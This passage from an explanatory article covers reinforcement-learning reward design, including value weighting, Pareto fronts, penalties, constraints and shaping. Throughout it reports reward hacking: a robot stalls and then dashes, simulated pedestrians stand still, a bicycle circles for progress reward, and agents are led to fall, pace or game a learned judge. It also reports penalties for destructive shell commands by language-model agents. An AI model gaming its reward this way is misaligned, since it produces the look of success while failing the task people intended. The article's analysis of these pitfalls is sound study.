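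They also prove that a sufficient weight always exists under their assumptions. As the weight rises, any policy with a lower ethical return eventually scores below the ethical policy. Because the task is finite, one weight can be high enough for the ethical policy to outscore all the others. With infinitely many policies, there might be no such weight, since some policies could come ever closer to the ethical policy's ethical return while gaining ever more task reward for each ethical point lost.

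Another assumption is that at least one policy never breaks a norm and earns the maximum praise. If no such policy exists, the agent has to weigh breaking norms against earning praise. The ethical reward adds the two parts, so the praise for using the bin twice would outweigh the penalty for hitting someone once. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues exclude genuine moral dilemmas from the start, and the designer would have to settle such cases before computing any weight.

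The guarantee also concerns the optimal policy, which the agent may not find. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), which reviews the method, says that the guarantee holds once the agent's policy is close enough to the optimum. In the civility game, a weight of 7.1 requires a close approximation because the ethical policy leads the regimented one by only 0.012. A weight of 20 would widen the lead to about 1.6 and leave the same policy optimal, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest sufficient weight because they want to change the original task as little as possible. Very large weights also make differences in task reward hard to detect among much larger numbers.

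The designer must also recompute the weight after changing the discount factor. With γ = 0.7, a reward of 1 that arrives four steps later is worth 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24, which matches the ethical policy's return. Computing the hull also requires a full model of the task. If the task is small enough to compute the hull, the designer has in effect found the ethical policy before the agent starts to learn it. The weight is still useful if other agents will train on the same reward.

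Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extend the approach to several values in order of priority and add linear programming to find the weights. They test it on a simulated autonomous vehicle with three values: safety, comfort and achievement, which stands for the vehicle's own task. The vehicle learns different behaviour when the order of the values changes. The researchers also measure how the amount of computation grows as they add values.

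### Policies that no weights select

Ethical embedding works because the designer wants an extreme, the highest possible ethical return. Some compromises between values cannot be selected by any choice of weights. Suppose three policies earn (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two values. If the weights are *w* and 1 − *w*, the first policy scores 10*w*, the second scores 10(1 − *w*) and the third always scores 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so the third is never selected.

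If the values are professionalism and proximity, a designer might still want (4, 4), the only policy of the three that serves both. But as the weight on proximity rises past one half, the agent switches straight from (10, 0) to (0, 10), never choosing (4, 4). Someone tuning the weights by hand would see only this jump and might conclude that the task allows no compromise.

If only the average over many runs matters, the weighted sum loses nothing by passing over (4, 4). An agent that tosses a fair coin before each run to choose between the two extreme policies earns (5, 5) on average, which beats (4, 4) on both values. But each run still yields (10, 0) or (0, 10), and the people in a burning building experience only one run. The designer has to decide whether balance is required in each run or only across runs.

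### Letting people choose from the Pareto front

The designer can compute the reasonable options and ask people to choose one, instead of choosing weights in advance. The standard criterion is Pareto dominance. As *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it, one policy dominates another if its expected return is at least as high on every value and higher on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. If the three policies above are the only options, all of them are on the front, including (4, 4).

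Osman and colleagues recommend this approach where merging the values into one number is infeasible or undesirable. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues carry it out for the firefighter in four steps:

1. They treat each value's alignment function as a separate reward.
2. An algorithm computes the returns of every policy on the front.
3. The people responsible for the protocol choose the pair of returns they prefer.
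4. A second algorithm recovers the policy behind that pair. In each state, it looks for an action whose immediate scores, plus the discounted returns available afterwards, add up to the chosen returns.

With γ = 0.7, the front for the starting fire contains 50 protocols. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues multiply all returns by 1 − γ, or 0.3, to bring them back to the range from −1 to +1. They suppose the decision-maker picks the protocol with the highest proximity score, which is 0.74; its professionalism score is 0.48. The recovered policy begins by evacuating someone immediately.

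They also score a cautious protocol written by hand: assess the situation, put the fire out completely, then evacuate everyone. It earns 0.83 for professionalism and 0.12 for proximity. Between these two protocols, a weighted sum would favour immediate rescue whenever the weight on proximity is more than about 0.56 times the weight on professionalism. With equal weights, the firefighter would therefore go straight in, which might surprise a designer who thought of equal weights as neutral.

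With the front, the designer doesn't have to choose weights, but the algorithm needs a model of the task, and someone has to choose among 50 options. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues expect that person to choose strictly by the value scores, but a fire officer may not know what a proximity score of 0.74 looks like at a fire. Watching a few simulated runs from different parts of the front would probably help. Each extra value also adds a dimension to the front, so a front for five values cannot be drawn on a page.

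Choosing from the front does not correct the scores, either. If the table's scores for rescues in severe fires are too high, the error affects all 50 protocols.

### Ranking values in strict order

A designer who is sure which value matters most can put the values in strict order. The agent maximises the most important value, uses the next one only to choose between policies that tie on the first, and continues down the list. Researchers call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way. It requires no weights or common units. Ranking a value first can give a different result from weighting it more heavily. For the two routes, putting efficiency first selects the city route regardless of the units used for fuel, whereas weights of 2 and 1 selected the highway.

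Ranking values in strict order can sacrifice much of a lower value for a tiny gain in a higher one. Suppose one protocol scores 0.83 for professionalism and 0.12 for proximity, and another scores 0.82 and 0.60. If professionalism ranks first, the agent chooses the first protocol, losing 0.48 in proximity to gain 0.01 in professionalism. If exact ties are rare, the lower values hardly influence behaviour. Designers can soften the order by letting the agent move on to the next value once the first reaches a good enough level, but then they have to choose that level. A related method puts a limit on total cost.

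Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that a fixed order gives each value the same importance in every situation. They use Peter Singer's example of someone who must choose between keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner and saving a drowning child. Saving the child matters more here, but philosophers widely accept that the order of such considerations can be reversed in other situations. For instance, a small benefit to a stranger might not justify breaking a serious promise.

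The scores can address part of the objection because they already depend on the state: a trivial benefit can score 0.01 and a life can score 1. That difference may be enough to reverse a decision made with weights, but not one made with a strict order, where even 0.01 on the higher-ranked value beats any amount of the lower-ranked one. The designer could let the order itself depend on the state, but would then need a rule for every kind of situation.

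Knoks and Slavkovik also criticise how the 2026 extension of ethical embedding ranks achievement, which can never come first but can come above some moral values. They regard achievement as self-interest, so an agent that ranks values this way will sometimes sacrifice morality to its own task. How serious this is depends on which values rank below achievement. For example, a vehicle that puts reaching its destination above its passengers' comfort is not obviously behaving immorally, but one that puts it above honesty might be.

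### Non-linear combinations

Other formulas can select a compromise that no weighted sum would. The simplest uses the lowest score. The policies (10, 0) and (0, 10) then each score 0, while (4, 4) scores 4, so the balanced policy is selected. Multiplying the scores gives 0, 0 and 16, which also favors the balanced policy, but this method is unreliable with negative scores because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

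*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview by Peter Vamplew and colleagues, cites work on gentler alternatives to taking only the lowest score. Soft maximin is a smoothed version of that rule, so improvements to the other values still count. Generalised Gini welfare functions sort the scores and give the most weight to the lowest, whichever value it belongs to.

With these formulas, unlike a weighted sum, the designer cannot score each step separately and hand the result to a standard algorithm. Suppose a run has two steps, one scoring (1, 0) and the other (0, 1). The totals are (1, 1), so the lower total is 1, but taking the lower score at each step and adding gives 0. The agent's choices have to depend on how much of each value it has collected so far, since a firefighter who has already earned a lot of professionalism should now turn to proximity. Including the running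 totals in the state makes this possible, but it can greatly increase the number of states.

The designer must also say whether the formula applies to each run or to the average over runs, because the choice can change the ranking. The coin-tossing agent's average returns are (5, 5), so taking the lower average gives it a score of 5 and ranks it above (4, 4). Taking the lower return in each run gives it 0 every time and ranks it below (4, 4). Units matter as much as they did for the weighted sum, because taking the lowest score means directly comparing numbers from different scales.

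### One reward or several

In 2021 David Silver and colleagues argued in *Reward Is Enough* that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce the abilities people associate with intelligence. They noted that when an agent has several objectives, one number can represent a weighted combination of them. Vamplew and others replied the next year in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough*. In the 2024 overview, Vamplew and colleagues stated the practical concern more cautiously, writing that a single reward may be a poor basis for alignment when several values or stakeholders conflict.

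The best argument for combining values into one number is that an agent can take only one action at a time, so it ends up following one policy however the conflict is settled. Keeping the values separate only postpones the decision, because someone still has to choose a policy from the Pareto front. Ethical embedding strengthens the case by showing that a weighted sum can enforce even a strict priority in a finite task. People can care about many things and still need one ranking of what to do, so it does not rebut the argument to say, as *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* does, that human values are inherently multi-objective.

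The best argument for keeping rewards separate is that combining them into a single number fixes the trade-off for everyone before anyone has seen the options. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, propose learning one shared set of reward functions, because people in a society largely agree about what each value means. They then learn different weights for groups of people who rank the values differently, and a policy for each group. If a brigade changed its priorities, it could keep the scores and change only the weights, provided it had stored them separately, since it could not recover them from the combined reward alone.

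Within each group, though, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues still use a weighted sum, so the two camps are closer in practice than their titles suggest. A single number is often enough to train an agent whose designer has settled the trade-off, but not enough for someone who later wants to change the trade-off or understand a decision.

Knoks and Slavkovik's analysis supports keeping the scores for that second purpose. They point out that with a single moral reward, an action can be good or bad in only one respect. The person who saves the drowning child has done the right thing but still has a reason to apologise to the friend, because the promise still counts even though it was outweighed. A total of +3 could come from +5 for the child and −2 for the promise, or from +3 and no promise at all, and only the separate scores show whether an apology is due. Separate scores are also useful in training.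 A firefighter who scores 0.83 for professionalism and 0.12 for proximity can see what to work on next, but would learn very little from the average, 0.475.

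## Setting penalties and the end of a run

A penalty is a negative reward attached to an action, an event or the passing of a step. Designers use penalties to discourage events such as collisions and to make an agent hurry. Both effects depend on when the run ends. A penalty of 1 per step takes 12 points off a run of 12 steps but only 3 off a run of 3. The agent usually has some control over how long its run lasts, and if failing ends the run, it also stops the penalties.

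### One corridor, three ways to avoid the goal

An agent stands in a corridor. A goal worth +10 lies 12 steps to its right, and a drop lies one step to its left. Falling costs 10, and either event ends the run. Every move costs *c*, and there is no discounting. The agent can choose between three returns:

- reaching the goal: 10 − 12*c*
- falling: −10 − *c*
- waiting, if waiting is free: 0

| Cost per move | Goal | Fall | Free waiting |
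|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | −10.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | −11 | 0 |
| 2 | −14 | −12 | 0 |

Waiting earns more than reaching the goal when 10 − 12*c* is less than 0, which happens when the penalty *c* exceeds about 0.83. If a designer doubles the penalty from 0.5 to 1 to make the agent faster, the agent will stay still instead.

The obvious remedy is to penalize waiting as well, or to make it impossible. Staying in the corridor forever then gives a lower return than any other choice, so the optimal agent takes whichever exit gives the higher return. Falling gives the higher return when −10 − *c* > 10 − 12*c*, that is, when *c* exceeds 20/11 (about 1.82), so at *c* = 2 the optimal agent walks off the edge.

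Both thresholds depend on the corridor's length. When the goal is 24 steps away, the agent's best choice becomes waiting at step costs above 0.42 and falling above 0.87. A step cost that worked in short corridors can therefore fail in a longer one.

A bonus for every step, like the one in *HLO-AMP*, can remove the incentive to fall. But if the bonus outweighs the step cost, the agent has an incentive to prolong the run. Suppose each step in the corridor earns a net reward of *b*, and the run stops after 100 steps. Going straight to the goal returns 10 + 12*b*, while wandering until time runs out returns 100*b*, which is more if *b* exceeds 0.114. If the agent can observe the time remaining, then for any positive *b* it earns the most by wandering for 88 steps and then walking to the goal.

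More generally, adding the same constant to every reward is harmless if all runs have the same length, since every run gains the same amount. If the agent can end the run, a positive constant favours long runs and a negative one favours short runs.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) reduces this to a task with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the run. In one version every reward is +1, so the agent should keep going, and in the other every reward is −1, so it should stop at once. The paper uses both versions to test programs that learn from human demonstrations. Many of these programs wrongly treat the end of a run as worth zero. Two implementations of one imitation algorithm matched the expert when the rewards were positive but did worse than random when they were negative. Another implementation of the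 same algorithm had the opposite bias. A robot that stays upright for a long time may therefore owe its score to a bias towards long runs.

These sums all concern the optimal policy, but an agent in training can end up standing still even when reaching the goal would give a higher return. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happens to simulated pedestrians that are penalized for the energy they use. At first a pedestrian moves at random and rarely reaches its goal, so it receives penalties for both time and movement. It hasn't yet learned to end the time penalty by reaching the goal, but it can reduce the movement penalty by slowing down, and eventually it stops moving.

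### The firefighter who does better by collapsing

The firefighter simulation contains a version of the corridor's drop. Under the rules Osman and colleagues published in December 2025, incapacitation ends the run but has no score of its own. Suppose three people are inside and the run otherwise begins from the default start, with a moderate fire and a healthy but unprepared firefighter. Only proximity counts, and there is no discounting.

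| Plan | Actions and proximity scores | Total | Firefighter at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | Contain the fire twice (0.2 + 0.2), evacuate three people (1 + 1 + 1) | 3.4 | Incapacitated |
| Safe | Update knowledge (−0.5), prepare equipment (−0.1), contain (0.2), suppress (0.5), evacuate three people (1 + 1 + 1) | 3.1 | Perfect health |

In the unprepared plan, the fire is out before the rescues begin, so each rescue lowers the firefighter's health by one level instead of two. The third rescue incapacitates the firefighter just as the last person gets out.

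A plan that keeps the firefighter's health above zero can score at most 3.1. Making three rescues without both preparations uses up all three levels of the firefighter's health, so a safe plan must include both preparations, which lowers its score by 0.6. The most it can earn by fighting a moderate fire is 0.7, and even a safe plan has to take slightly longer than necessary to put the fire out to earn that much. One aggressive suppression would put the fire out and earn 0.5, but containing the fire first and then suppressing what remains earns two rewards instead of one.

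Any penalty above 0.3 for incapacitation would put the safe plan ahead. Giving professionalism a quarter as much weight as proximity would also do so, because the safe plan earns 5.9 for professionalism and the unprepared one at most 4.6. But someone who picks the protocol with the most proximity from the Pareto front would get the one that incapacitates the firefighter.

The version that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues published in February 2026 gives −1 for incapacitation. The last rescue then counts −1 instead of +1, and the unprepared plan drops from 3.4 to 1.4, assuming that the earlier injury rules still apply and the run still stops at incapacitation. In the February paper's own transition table, however, the firefighter is injured only when the fire is at level 3 or above. If the levels count up from 0 for no fire, as they do in the paper's score table, a moderate fire is at level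 2 and the unprepared plan would not hurt anyone.

The same version introduced a different problem by removing the goal states. Its runs last 50 actions, and the safe plan takes only seven. For the remaining 43, the five original actions achieve nothing and each scores −1 on both values, while going up or down the stairs scores 0. If using the stairs changes nothing except the floor, the best way to use the remaining actions is to go up and down repeatedly.

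Pacing after the rescue is harmless, but the firefighter gets the same total by pacing for 43 steps first and rescuing people afterwards. Delay does no physical harm in this simulation, and it now loses no points either, even on proximity. Under the December rules every action carried a penalty, so the firefighter lost a point for each wasted step.

The simulated firefighters in the February experiments would not pace reliably. They choose actions at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the expected future reward. If two moves carried no penalty and five actions carried a penalty of 1, the firefighters would spend nearly half of their spare steps on penalized actions, such as evacuating an empty building.

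Ending the run when everyone is out and the fire is extinguished would fix the pacing, and a small penalty per step would restore the incentive to hurry. But with the December injury rules and the −1 for incapacitation, a penalty above 0.725 per step would recreate the problem with the corridor's drop, because the best policy would be to attempt two reckless rescues in the moderate fire, the second of which incapacitates the firefighter and ends the run.

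### Charging for unfinished work

For the simulated pedestrians, standing still can be the optimal policy as well as a trap in training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues take the energy a walker uses each second, per kilogram of body weight, to be

*e*ₛ + *e*_w*v*²

where *v* is the speed in metres per second and typical values are *e*ₛ = 2.23 and *e*_w = 1.26. The most economical speed is √(*e*ₛ/*e*_w), about 1.33 metres per second. Walking a distance *d* at that speed uses 2√(*e*ₛ*e*_w)*d*, or about 3.35 joules per kilogram for each metre.

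Kwiatkowski and colleagues stop each run after 20 seconds. A pedestrian who starts 20 metres from the goal needs 15 seconds and 67 joules per kilogram to get there, but uses only 45 joules per kilogram by standing still until time runs out. Standing still uses less energy than walking whenever the time limit is less than twice the walking time. A longer limit would solve this, but it would slow training, and nobody knows in advance how long a dense crowd will take to clear. Instead, they penalize each pedestrian at the end of the run for the distance it has left.

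They tried two ways of calculating the final penalty. One assumes that the pedestrian would walk the remaining distance *d* at the most economical speed, which gives a penalty of 2√(*e*ₛ*e*_w)*d*. This is too low in a crowd, where pushing on takes more energy than a clear, straight walk, so a pedestrian can save energy by stopping short and accepting the penalty. In training, pedestrians learned to creep towards the goal and accept the penalty for the distance left.

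The other calculation uses the pedestrian's own average speed towards the goal, giving a penalty of (*e*ₛ/*v* + *e*_w*v*)*d*. At an average of 0.1 metres per second, the penalty is about 22.4 joules per kilogram for each remaining metre, nearly seven times as much as before. Kwiatkowski and colleagues set a minimum speed of 0.1 in this formula. Without it, a pedestrian who had barely moved would receive an enormous penalty, which destabilises training, and one who had walked backwards would receive a negative penalty, which is a reward.

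The penalty helped in their tests, but only partly. They took pedestrians who had already learned to cross a crowded circle and switched them to the energy reward. With neither a final penalty nor the extra reward that designers often add for approaching the goal, the pedestrians soon stood still for the whole run. With the average-speed penalty, they kept some of their skill, but fewer of them reached the goal. Turning off discounting also worked for pedestrians who had already learned to cross. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, a penalty at the end of a 20-second run counts for only 13% as much as the same penalty at the start, which removes much of the disadvantage of standing still.

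### Waiting for the last moment

Discounting can also make an agent procrastinate. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2022) trained a four-legged robot to reach a position within six seconds. The robot receives its task reward only in the last second, based on how close it is to the target, but is penalised throughout for torque, collisions and jerky movement. It can therefore slow down or take a detour to avoid penalties without losing any task reward, as long as it arrives in time, whereas a robot that must hold a commanded speed has to trade accuracy against smoothness at every step. The robot learned to cross gaps of up to 1.2 metres, compared with 0.15 metres for one trained to follow a speed command.

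But walking costs more than standing, and discounting shrinks later costs. With a discount factor of 0.99, putting off a walk by 100 steps cuts its penalties to 37% of their original weight. The task reward arrives at the same time either way. The robot therefore learned to stand around and then dash for the target. Rudin and colleagues corrected this with a stalling penalty:

−1 if the speed is below 0.1 m/s and the target is more than 0.5 m away, otherwise 0

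They scale the penalty to be small compared with the other terms. The robot could presumably avoid it by shuffling at 0.11 metres per second, but that uses energy too, so the robot has less to gain.

Similarly, if the final reward period is too short, the robot learns to leap or lean towards the target at the last instant. In simulation the run ends before it lands, but a real robot would hit the floor.

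### How large a failure penalty has to be

A designer can sometimes calculate a penalty that makes every unfinished run worse than every finished one. *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (Bakker, Massoli and colleagues, 2024) trains an agent to tune a design, such as the position of an antenna, with as few calls as possible to a computationally intensive simulator. Each call gives a reward of −1. If that were the only rule, the best policy would be to make no calls and never finish, which would earn the highest possible return, 0.

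Their agent may make at most *L* calls. If it has made *l* calls when time runs out, it receives a final penalty of

−(*L* − *l*) − 1

The penalty brings the total reward of any failed run to −(*L* + 1). Suppose *L* is 50 and the agent gives up after 12 calls. Its reward so far is −12, and the penalty subtracts another 39, for a total of −51. An agent that uses all 50 calls without success gets a penalty of 1 and also ends at −51. A successful run returns at least −50, so it always scores higher than a failed one.

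This compares single runs, and the ranking of policies can still be surprising. A policy that always makes all 50 calls and succeeds nine times in ten returns −50.1 on average. A policy that makes five calls and succeeds half the time returns −28. The agent would prefer the second policy, although it fails five times as often. A designer who cares mostly about the success rate needs a larger penalty. The top-up also treats all failures alike, so an agent that nearly reached the target gets no credit for it.

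For failures the agent can avoid entirely, such as falling, the minimum penalty depends on how much reward the agent gives up by staying safe. In the corridor where the agent has to keep moving, reaching the goal gives a return of 10 − 12*c*, and falling with a penalty of *p* gives −*p* − *c*. Reaching the goal gives the higher return when *p* is greater than 11*c* − 10. At *c* = 2, the penalty has to exceed 12, which is why 10 was not enough.

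Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, worked out a general version with discounting. They divide the states into those from which the agent can still avoid failure forever and those from which it can't. A robot that has just rolled off a shelf has not hit the floor yet, but it is already in the second group. Any penalty above the following amount guarantees that every optimal policy avoids failure wherever it can:

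*p*\* = [*R*_lost · (1 − γ^(*T*+1)) / (1 − γ) + (*R*_out − *R*_in) / γ − *V*_min] / γ^*T*

The symbols mean:

- *T*: the largest number of steps that failure can take once it is unavoidable
- *R*_lost: the highest reward for any step taken after failure has become unavoidable
- *R*_out: the highest reward for any step that leads to a state where failure is unavoidable
- *R*_in: the lowest reward for any step after which the agent can still avoid failure
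- *V*_min: the return of the best safe policy from the worst starting state that still has one

Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step it takes on the shelf and 0 while it falls, and γ is 0.9. Staying safe forever returns −10, so *V*_min is −10, *R*_in is −1, and *R*_lost and *R*_out are both 0. The penalty must exceed (1/0.9 + 10) / 0.9^*T*, which is 15.2 if a fall takes at most three steps and 31.9 if it can take ten, because the agent discounts a later impact more heavily when it rolls off.

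Designers should therefore attach the penalty as early as they can, to crossing the edge of the shelf rather than hitting the floor. The formula also shows how other parts of a reward function can make a failure penalty too small. Step costs in safe states lower *V*_min, and rewards in states that are already lost raise *R*_lost, so both increase the penalty required.

In one example, a simplified satellite has to hold an orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the only reward is 1 at the exact target, any positive penalty for either failure is enough. If the satellite also gets 1 for being near the right height at any speed, it can earn reward while passing through at high speed, and the penalty has to be at least 111. Replacing that extra reward with a deduction for speed and fuel use raises the minimum to 136.

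The guarantee assumes that actions have predictable results, that rewards have upper and lower limits, and that there is a limit on how long an unavoidable failure can take. The designer rarely knows all the quantities in the formula, and the sufficient penalty it gives may be larger than the task needs. A larger penalty does no harm in theory, but in practice a very large one can discourage an agent from exploring and make learning unstable, so Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best. They leave open whether the guarantee still holds when a neural network approximates the returns, as in most modern systems.

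### Penalising violations that don't affect the result

Some behaviour is unacceptable even when the agent completes the task. An agent that phones a company to settle a customer's bill might call outside business hours, skip an identity check or keep ringing someone who has asked it to stop. A reward for settling the bill doesn't discourage these violations, and may encourage them if they help settle it. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) adds penalties for such violations while keeping the reward for the result.

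Some developers train a language model by having it attempt the same task several times and comparing each attempt's reward with the group average. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them. A penalty for violations can still make the rewards differ, because usually some attempts contain a violation and others don't.

A program checks each action against written rules. It subtracts λ from an action's score if the action breaks a rule, and adds β if a rule requires the action, such as reading a file before overwriting it. Li and Shi scale these scores separately from the reward for the result, so that neither dominates, and phase them out once the model complies.

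They tested the method on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which an agent types commands into a real shell. The penalties covered destructive commands, such as those that delete a whole directory or a database. They trained a small model (4 billion parameters) five times with each reward.

| Average per attempt | Reward for the result only | With penalties added |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 3.71 | 0.66 |
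| Success rate | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Productive actions | about 4 | about 13 |

The difference in success is well within the variation between training runs. The model took about three times as many productive actions, so it did not avoid violations by doing less. But it hardly ever solved a task with either reward, so there was little success for the penalties to reduce. The results from Li and Shi's simulated system administration and customer service tasks are more encouraging, because success stayed high while violations fell almost to zero. Those tasks are much simpler, however, and Li and Shi list testing a highly capable model on realistic tasks as the next step.

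In a separate experiment, Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, penalising each step that produced an error but giving no reward for the result. With only the penalty, success fell to essentially zero in all three training runs. A model can avoid errors by attempting nothing, just as the agent in the corridor avoids every penalty by waiting. Adding credit for good steps prevented the collapse in only one run in three.

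From these and other tests they draw four rules:

1. **Penalise a specific action that a program can check.** If the penalty is for making no progress, the agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
2. **Let the reward for the result drive the task.** When every attempt fails, the penalty may be the only thing the agent can learn from, and the easiest way to reduce it is to stop acting.
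3. **Reward the action that should replace the violation.** A penalty only discourages, so the agent needs some reason to move towards the correct behaviour. Without this credit, training was slower and less stable.
4. **Make the correct action easy to find and hard to fake.** Credit cannot reinforce something the agent never tries, so Li and Shi start with a few scripted demonstrations. They also advise against letting a learned judge decide what counts as compliance, since the agent may learn to game the judge.

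In one comparison, a model that judged its own actions caught every violation, but about 6% of its alarms were false. Training on those judgements left the model with no successes, while training on the written rules produced a 33% success rate, though this varied a lot between runs.

The robot's stalling penalty works even though it seems to break the first of these rules by punishing a lack of movement. The robot cannot escape the penalty by doing nothing, because the run continues and the penalties add up. A language model that gives up usually ends its attempt, which also ends the penalties. Before penalising inaction, a designer should check whether inaction ends the run.

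Penalties also have to enforce rules that suit the task. In simulated airline customer service, training with general rules of good procedure pushed the agent back into inaction, because the easiest way to never break "confirm before calling" was to avoid risky calls. Rules taken from the airline's own policy, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, prevented this. But they did no better on average than rewarding the result alone, because the hard part was working out which of several permitted changes the customer wanted.

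### A price or a limit

A fixed penalty determines how much risk an agent will accept for a given reward. If an attempt to overtake earns a racing car 2 points and a crash loses it 10, the attempt is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crash is below 20%. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers that threshold to 2%. With a low penalty the car forces its way past others, and with a very high one it may stay behind a slower car for the whole race.

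Designers often know how many crashes they can accept but not how large the penalty for each one should be. A constrained Markov decision process lets them state the limit directly. The agent maximises its expected return while keeping a separate total, the expected cost, at or below the limit.

Suppose policy A earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 5, policy B earns 4 at a cost of 0, and the limit on expected cost is 2. Always following A would exceed the limit, so the best choice is to follow A in 40% of runs and B in the rest. The expected cost is then 0.4 × 5 = 2, exactly at the limit, and the expected reward is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4.

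No fixed penalty makes this mix the only optimal policy. If each unit of cost subtracts λ from the reward, A scores 10 − 5λ and B scores 4. The agent always follows A and exceeds the limit when λ is below 1.2, and always follows B and earns only 4 when λ is above 1.2. At exactly 1.2, both policies and every mixture of them score 4, so the right mix is optimal, but so is following A every time.

Massiani and colleagues make the same point about constrained problems in general. There is always a penalty that makes the best permitted policy optimal, but other policies may be optimal too, and the agent may settle on one that breaks the limit. The exception is a limit of zero, for which the answer in the example is B, and any λ above 1.2 selects it. Their minimum penalty also works because it concerns failures that the agent can avoid completely. Where chance makes some failures unavoidable, they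 recommend a limit on risk instead, and expect penalties to produce a worse policy.

In practice, algorithms for constrained problems often treat λ as a price that changes during training. Mathematicians call it a Lagrange multiplier. After each round of practice, the algorithm updates it by

λ ← max(0, λ + *k* × (cost − limit))

where *k* is a small positive number. The price goes up when the agent exceeds the limit and down when it stays below. In the example, each round with A raises λ by 3*k* and each round with B lowers it by 2*k*, so λ hovers around 1.2 while the agent switches back and forth. The two movements balance when the agent follows A 40% of the time, which is the right mix. But this is an average over the whole of training. If the designer simply keeps the last policy, it will be either A or B, and A costs two and a half times the limit.

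Even the correct mix meets the limit only on average, since four runs in ten still have a cost of 5. An average limit may be acceptable for a delivery robot's battery use. If the cost measures injuries to a firefighter, the brigade would probably want a limit on each run.

In experiments, setting a limit on violations does not always work better than penalizing them. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark of simulated safety tasks in which training with ordinary penalties produced policies that met the constraints and outperformed those from algorithms designed for constrained problems. A fixed penalty is also simpler to implement and leaves the reward function unchanged during training, so it is a reasonable first choice when the designer can tolerate some error in the final rate of violations.

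## Adding intermediate rewards to guide learning

A penalty can steer an agent away from harm, but it does not help the agent find a goal it has never reached. Suppose a robot chooses among four actions at each step, and only one sequence of ten actions opens a door. If the reward function gives 1 for opening the door and 0 otherwise, a robot acting at random succeeds about once in a million (4¹⁰) runs. Every other run returns 0, even if the robot gets the first nine actions right.

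Researchers call a reward like this sparse. A dense reward gives the agent useful numbers at most steps. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) describes two difficulties with sparse rewards. Until the agent reaches the goal by chance, nothing guides its search, because all failed runs have the same return. After its first success, it still has to work out which of its actions contributed. The Generals.io agent could learn from wins and losses alone partly because it practised against itself, so one side won however badly both played.

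### What designers add

Distance terms reward the agent for getting closer to something. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) trains a robot footballer with separate reward terms for moving closer to the ball, moving the ball closer to the goal, and facing the ball. Scoring a goal earns +10. In longer tasks, designers often add a bonus for each subgoal, such as picking up a key before opening a door.

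Walking robots are usually rewarded for staying upright, since a robot that falls over in the first second never practises anything else. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, uses the example of balancing a pole on a moving cart. If the agent loses reward only when the pole crashes, all earlier positions look equally good until it has learned which ones lead to a crash. If the reward also depends on the pole's angle, the agent soon gets evidence that tilting is bad.

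A flat bonus for every step without a fall is less useful. Syarubany, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* that the bonus is the same whichever action the robot takes, so it doesn't help a robot that has begun to tip over. It can also make standing still worthwhile. They therefore cut the bonus to a tenth of its size until the robot has touched the ball.

### How a bonus for progress makes circling pay

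Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses a bicycle on a short track to show how a sensible intermediate reward can go wrong. The track has four positions, numbered here from left to right, with the goal just past position 4. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the last, which reaches the goal and gives 100. With no discounting, riding straight from position 1 to the goal returns −3 + 100 = 97.

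To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each move to the right between positions, which now earns −1 + 3 = 2. A move to the left still earns −1. Riding straight to the goal now returns 106. But moving right and then left again brings the bicycle back to where it started with a net reward of 1, and it can repeat this any number of times. A hundred such trips before the ride to the goal raise the return to 206, and a thousand raise it to 1,106.

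Discounting limits how much the agent gains by going back and forth but may not eliminate that gain. At position 4, the agent can finish for a reward of 100 or go back and forth forever. Going back and forth is worth about 49 with γ = 0.99, so the agent finishes, but about 499 with γ = 0.999, so it never finishes. The two options are worth the same when γ is about 0.995. A designer who raises the discount factor to make the agent more far-sighted could therefore cause a previously harmless intermediate reward to keep the agent from finishing the task.

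Knox describes the general problem by reading the return as an instruction to the agent. If each action towards the goal earns 1 and every other action earns 0, the return is the number of actions towards the goal. The agent's task is then to take as many of these actions as possible, and it can't take any more once it reaches the goal.

### The bicycle and the footballer

Klassen's bicycle is a simplified version of a real case. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen quotes the passage in which they wrote that "such behavior was actually rewarded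 by the reinforcement function".

A bicycle riding in a circle with a 30-metre radius gets about 60 metres closer to a distant goal during half of each lap and moves the same distance away during the other half. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained and moving away is not penalized, the bicycle is rewarded for those 60 metres on every lap.

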